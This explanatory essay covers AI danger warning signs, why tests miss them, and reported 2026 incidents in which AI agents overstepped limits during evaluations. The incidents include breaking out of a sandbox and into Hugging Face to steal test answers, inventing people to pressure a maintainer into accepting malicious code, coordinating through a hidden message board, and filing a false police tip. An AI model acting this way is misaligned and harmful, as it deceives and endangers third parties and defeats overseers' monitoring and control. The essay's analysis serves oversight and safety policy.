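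Views on self-replication have changed. Shevlane and colleagues included it in their 2023 list of dangerous capabilities, but Anthropic decided in 2024 that it should only prompt further tests, and Karnofsky's six tripwires do not include it. The case for watching it is that people might be unable to shut down a model that had spread to many computers. But copying a model onto a rented computer mostly requires ordinary technical skills, and an AI could take over from inside its developer's computers without copying itself elsewhere.

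Self-replication tests are therefore better at showing whether a company could contain a model than whether the model is heading for a takeover. A developer that finds its model can copy itself has reason to strengthen security before giving the model more freedom. Karnofsky suggested that developers might also need tripwires for planning, coordination and evading oversight. The ability to evade oversight could be a more useful sign than replication, since it would help an AI whether or not it escapes.

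The ability to do AI research differs from the other warning signs because it can change when they appear. Google recommends stricter security for this ability than for weapons, hacking and manipulation. On a scale developed by RAND, it recommends level 2, with some additions, for models at its critical levels in those three areas. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams. Google reasons that someone with the fully automated researcher and enough computing power could soon reach abilities far beyond its other critical levels.

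### Does automated research come too late to warn?

The main objection to using AI research as a warning sign is that the danger may already be close by the time anyone notices it. Google's critical level for acceleration requires that AI "has been used to accelerate AI development" and that progress has sped up substantially as a result. A model can meet this definition only after the acceleration has happened. Anthropic also noticed an earlier acceleration after it had happened.

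Faster research can make other alarms late too. Suppose a developer sets its alarm at 42 hours, expecting time horizons to double every 3.6 months. AI then doubles the pace of research, and the doubling time falls to 1.8 months. Time horizons now grow from 42 hours to 160 in about three and a half months, but safeguards still take four. The safeguards would be two weeks late even if the developer noticed the alarm immediately. If the developer had to wait three months for the next test, they would be three and a half months late.

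Karnofsky partly accepts the objection. He argues that society may need to prepare for many risks before AI research reaches his tripwire, including some that still seem speculative. Countries might need an agreement that keeps competition over AI, and over the scarce equipment for making chips, from becoming violent. Companies might need security that could stop the best foreign spies, and a widely accepted plan for detecting models that seek power. These preparations could take years, so if they have to be finished before AI automates research, the warning has to come from something earlier.

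Developers could watch for partial automation of AI research as an early warning. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), from an expert workshop, sets two thresholds for autonomous AI research and recommends four policies for developers to adopt before models reach them. It also proposes measurable indicators of when the policies are justified. Anthropic's former threshold for entry-level research could also have served as an early warning. An alarm based on the company's doubts about that threshold in February 2026 would have come about nine months before it announced that it had met the higher one.

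Developers could also track how much research work AI completes without correction, or how much of their computing power for experiments AI agents control. These measures might change before the overall pace does, but they would be more likely to raise false alarms. An alarm based on the amount of code written by AI would already have gone off at Google, which found no significant acceleration in October 2026. It is still unclear whether that alarm would have been false or just early.

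Developers can also gain time by acting on forecasts, as Anthropic did in November. If they published their forecasts regularly, with dates and probabilities, outsiders could see after a few rounds how often each developer had predicted an acceleration that didn't happen, or missed one that did.

Whether the warning comes too late also depends on the danger. Automated AI research is no longer much use as a warning of advanced hacking, which has already arrived. It could still be an early warning of AI-designed weapons or robot armies, because laboratories and factories take time to build even if research speeds up. The warning is most likely to come too late for a takeover that begins inside an AI company, where a model doing the research might already have the computers and access it needs.

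## Why might a warning be missed or ignored?

An AI model can go from nearly always failing at a task to usually succeeding while its underlying skill improves steadily, and tests often can't show how close it is to succeeding. There were more direct warnings in 2026, when models attacked real organisations during hacking tests, but in some cases the people responsible took months to notice. Companies paused part of their work in response, while governments relied mainly on voluntary measures.

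### How steady progress becomes sudden success

Many dangerous tasks consist of a long series of steps, and one uncorrected mistake can ruin the attempt. If a model completes each step with probability p, and its mistakes are independent, it completes n steps with probability pⁿ. It therefore completes a 50-step task about 0.5% of the time if it is 90% reliable at each step, and about 61% of the time if it is 99% reliable.

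In the next table, each row halves the rate of mistakes.

| Mistakes per 100 steps | Completes 10 steps | Completes 50 steps | Completes 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 0.5% | Under 0.01% |
| 5 | 60% | 8% | Under 0.01% |
| 2.5 | 78% | 28% | 0.6% |
| 1.25 | 88% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.625 | 94% | 73% | 29% |

A developer that ran only the 50-step test would see success rise from 0.5% to 8%, and might conclude that the danger was still distant. But if the rate of mistakes per step halved twice more, the model would pass 50%. The 200-step task would look impossible for even longer. Counting mistakes per step would show the trend from the beginning.

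Real mistakes are not independent, and models can often correct the mistakes they detect, so the exact figures will differ. The pattern also doesn't apply to tasks where failed attempts are acceptable, such as searching for a software flaw.

### The dispute over "emergent" abilities

Researchers argued about sudden jumps in ability well before current models existed. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if larger models had it and smaller ones didn't, so it couldn't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. In one of their examples, arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, scores stayed near zero as models grew, then rose sharply.

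Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of the apparent jumps in ability came from the scoring. An arithmetic test that accepts only an exactly correct answer gives no credit to a model that gets most of the digits right. When they gave partial credit, the same models improved smoothly with size. They also found that over 92% of the apparent jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, occurred under two scoring rules.

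Both papers fit the step calculation, in which skill grows smoothly but success at the whole task does not. Schaeffer and colleagues' result is useful to testers because partial credit can reveal progress early. It is less reassuring about danger, because real-world success is often all or nothing. An attack that gets through all but the last layer of a browser's protection may be useless to the attacker, but the next model may get through that layer too.

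Later researchers tried to predict the jumps:

- Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared about 100 public models. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and weaker models' results predicted stronger models' results.
- Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, gave weaker models extra training on a task, which made the jump appear earlier. In some cases they could predict the ability of models that used up to four times as much computing power.

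If training compute triples each year, as in Anthropic's example, a fourfold increase takes about 15 months. Better training methods would shorten that warning time. The two studies also used ordinary tests of reasoning, knowledge and programming, so it is uncertain how well their methods would predict a model's ability to run a cyberattack from start to finish.

### What tests fail to measure

A test stops being informative once most models pass it. By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of its quick biology tests, so the results were no longer strong evidence that a new model was low-risk, nor were they strong evidence that it was high-risk. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic found that being uncertain about the risk gave it a weak case for asking other companies and governments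 to act.

Weak elicitation can hide an ability that a determined user would find. A model that makes mistakes on 10% of steps would complete the 50-step task 0.5% of the time. If a user added a program that caught and repaired half of those mistakes, the model would succeed 8% of the time, about 15 times as often, without being retrained. Testers who didn't think of adding such a program would badly underestimate the model.

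Tests also tend to measure abilities one at a time. In one of the 2026 incidents, Claude Mythos 5 tried to publish malicious software while solving a hacking puzzle. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. After several failed attempts to get the money, it found an email provider it could use. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model exploited no complex flaws. The attack depended on persistence and a combination of ordinary skills, which a hacking score hardly measures.

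If long-term planning develops slowly in AI systems, people have more time to study hacking and persuasion before they are combined with it. But those abilities keep improving in the meantime, so the first system that plans well may already be highly skilled at hacking.

The most capable model may be one that outsiders can't test. The strongest model in the attack on Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described risks as emerging during development. A test just before release comes too late to warn of these risks.

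Models may also recognise a test or hold back during it, which makes a low score less reassuring.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the hacking ability of GPT-5.6 Sol and the research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse and switched off the safeguards it uses in products. The models were only permitted to connect to a program that supplied software packages. They found a zero-day in this program, used it to reach a machine with internet access, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test. They broke into Hugging Face and took solutions from its main database.

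Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and was already investigating when OpenAI made contact. OpenAI (2026) says its own security team also noticed the unusual activity. Its July account does not give the time between the escape and its detection.

OpenAI may have missed an earlier, milder warning. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that researchers later discovered that OpenAI's agents had built their own message board. The technology site tbreak reports that the agents used it for months before the attack. If so, OpenAI overlooked the message board for much longer than the attack lasted, but the evidence for the date is thin.

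OpenAI had already rated Sol's hacking ability High, but its framework required safeguards at that level only before release, and this was an internal test. OpenAI had also focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, and did not monitor every run in which models used tools.

After the attack, OpenAI shut down the prototype and temporarily stopped running its leading models in research systems where they could execute code or reach the internet. It then introduced stronger isolation and extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and tests in which models at least as capable as Sol use tools. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes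 that the alert is false.

### The UK AI Security Institute's incident

AISI had a similar problem days later, although its agents did not have to escape because they already had internet access. It was comparing seven models on two simulated networks, with the developers' hacking filters turned off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the 122 runs, between 25 and 28 July. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

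In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. One agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same task, and later agents found and used what it had left. AISI found no resulting harm, but said that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

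Some prompts contained errors that led agents to believe, wrongly, that they could not solve the task within its limits. But agents also broke the limits in runs where they had everything they needed, so the errors explain only part of the behaviour.

AISI noticed the behaviour on 28 July, up to three days after it began, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. The alert came from general security monitoring, because nobody was watching the test itself. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models internet access and, by its own account, did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

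It paused its riskiest hacking tests, tightened controls on internet access and added monitoring that can block an action as it happens. It resumed most testing about two months later, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### Anthropic's late discoveries

Anthropic found its own incidents only after reading about OpenAI's. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs, and within a day it had identified three cases, the earliest from April, in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed anything.

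In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic discovered that its review had missed some runs. It found a fourth break-in, from January, in those runs. It then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

Anthropic's explanation of the incidents also changed. In July, it described them as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (getting models to behave as intended), because the models had apparently believed they were in a simulation. By September, Anthropic (2026) had concluded that the models had dismissed considerable evidence to the contrary and pursued their task recklessly. It admitted that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs.

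Anthropic had already seen milder versions of both problems and described them in the reports it publishes with new models. For example, in a business test, Claude Fable 5 had called price-fixing unethical but later found excuses for doing it. But Anthropic's checks before release had not shown that the problems could become this severe. When Anthropic recreated part of the situation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models still did so about 30% of the time.

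On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a larger group of less serious actions in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had used a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around data access restrictions. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

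The form case shows how long even a simple error can go unnoticed. Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it might have information about a homicide, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

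| Incident | When it happened | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | Not given in OpenAI's July account |
| Agents target real people in AISI's test | 25–28 July 2026 | Up to three days |
| Earliest break-in that Anthropic disclosed in July | April 2026 | About three months |
| Break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | About seven months |
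| Claude's false tip to the police | July 2026 | About two months, including the time to report it |

These delays all happened because each organisation watched the work it considered most dangerous, while the problems began in other work. In the spring, Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says this work overlooked evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. A hacking test seemed safe because its targets were supposed to be imaginary.

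### OpenAI's pause and its framework

OpenAI had committed in its framework to pausing development once a model reached Critical, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The actual pause covered only some of its work, and eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* calls it "narrower than the word implies". For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. It also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and kept some Astra and hacking research on hold until it could move the work to more secure systems.

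Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how strictly one reads it. The framework requires safeguards during development at the Critical level, and OpenAI let work resume as it met the new security requirements. That is defensible, but OpenAI both wrote the requirements and decided when it had met them. The pause was still a real change, since Fortune describes it as the company's first pause in any development over safety.

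In September, OpenAI shelved another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. OpenAI's capability thresholds could not have given this warning, because they measure what a model can do and the problem was how it behaved.

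Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI is now revising the framework. A revision could close the gap in internal testing that the July attack exposed. It could also make OpenAI's future conduct harder to compare with its past promises.

### Anthropic's abandoned promise

Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone in February, five months before it disclosed the break-ins. Besides the danger that less careful competitors would set the pace, it gave these reasons:

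- Its thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected, and tests could not settle whether a model had crossed them.
- Governments had moved slowly, and American policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to provide the safeguards needed at higher levels. RAND, for example, considered security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

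Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes Anthropic's new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic must make a strong argument that its models are safe, but it also decides whether the argument is strong enough, and it can change the policy at any time. Mowshowitz objects that people had made important decisions relying on the old promise. The new policy also no longer requires Anthropic to maintain the practical ability to pause, so the company might be unprepared to pause in an emergency.

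Ambiguity is the weakest of Anthropic's reasons. Under the old policy, Anthropic could handle it by treating a model as dangerous until tests showed otherwise, as it did with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The argument about safeguards is stronger, because if the required safeguards are impossible, promising to have them before continuing means promising to stop indefinitely, and competitors might not stop. But a company could accept this argument and still promise a shorter pause to investigate a serious incident.

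Anthropic paused some work that summer without being required to. It suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. OpenAI responded similarly, even though its framework still imposed duties during development and Anthropic had dropped its promise. Public embarrassment and the need to repair insecure systems may have mattered more than either policy.

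Mowshowitz worries about a harder case, in which a company would have to stop for months while competitors overtook it. Neither company faced that choice in the summer of 2026. Anthropic says it would support a verifiable agreement to pace AI development across the industry, which would help a company that paused lose less ground to competitors.

### Do incidents move governments?

Two months before the attack on Hugging Face, AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, said that the speed of AI compared with that of governments kept her awake. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) noted that most governments had no safety review system for AI like those for new drugs or cars.

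After the incidents, several governments acted within weeks or months:

- The White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking ability of advanced American models. It is voluntary, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*.
- In September, Britain's prime minister promised to work towards standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI is helping to write technical guidance but says it does not seek to make it mandatory.
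- Anthropic's October disclosures prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems, IANS reports.
- Australia's government published guidance called *Securing AI testing environments*.

The incidents got governments' attention, but governments responded mostly with advice and voluntary testing. It is also unclear whether the incidents affected when the White House framework was completed. Officials finished it by 4 August, two weeks after OpenAI's disclosure, so they had probably begun work before the disclosure.

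Governments also depend on companies' cooperation. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House about Astra's delay, according to an official cited in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) warns that its access has been under threat.

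The response may have been limited because the harm was. Nobody died, the most serious incidents occurred in tests with safeguards off, and the companies could point to specific repairs. Dwarkesh Patel expects that society would stop and fix the problem after AI killed a thousand people, but this remains untested. A government that waits for visible harm may miss smaller incidents that would justify acting sooner. If Anthropic had not searched its own records, the victims it contacted might never have learned that an AI model had broken into their systems.
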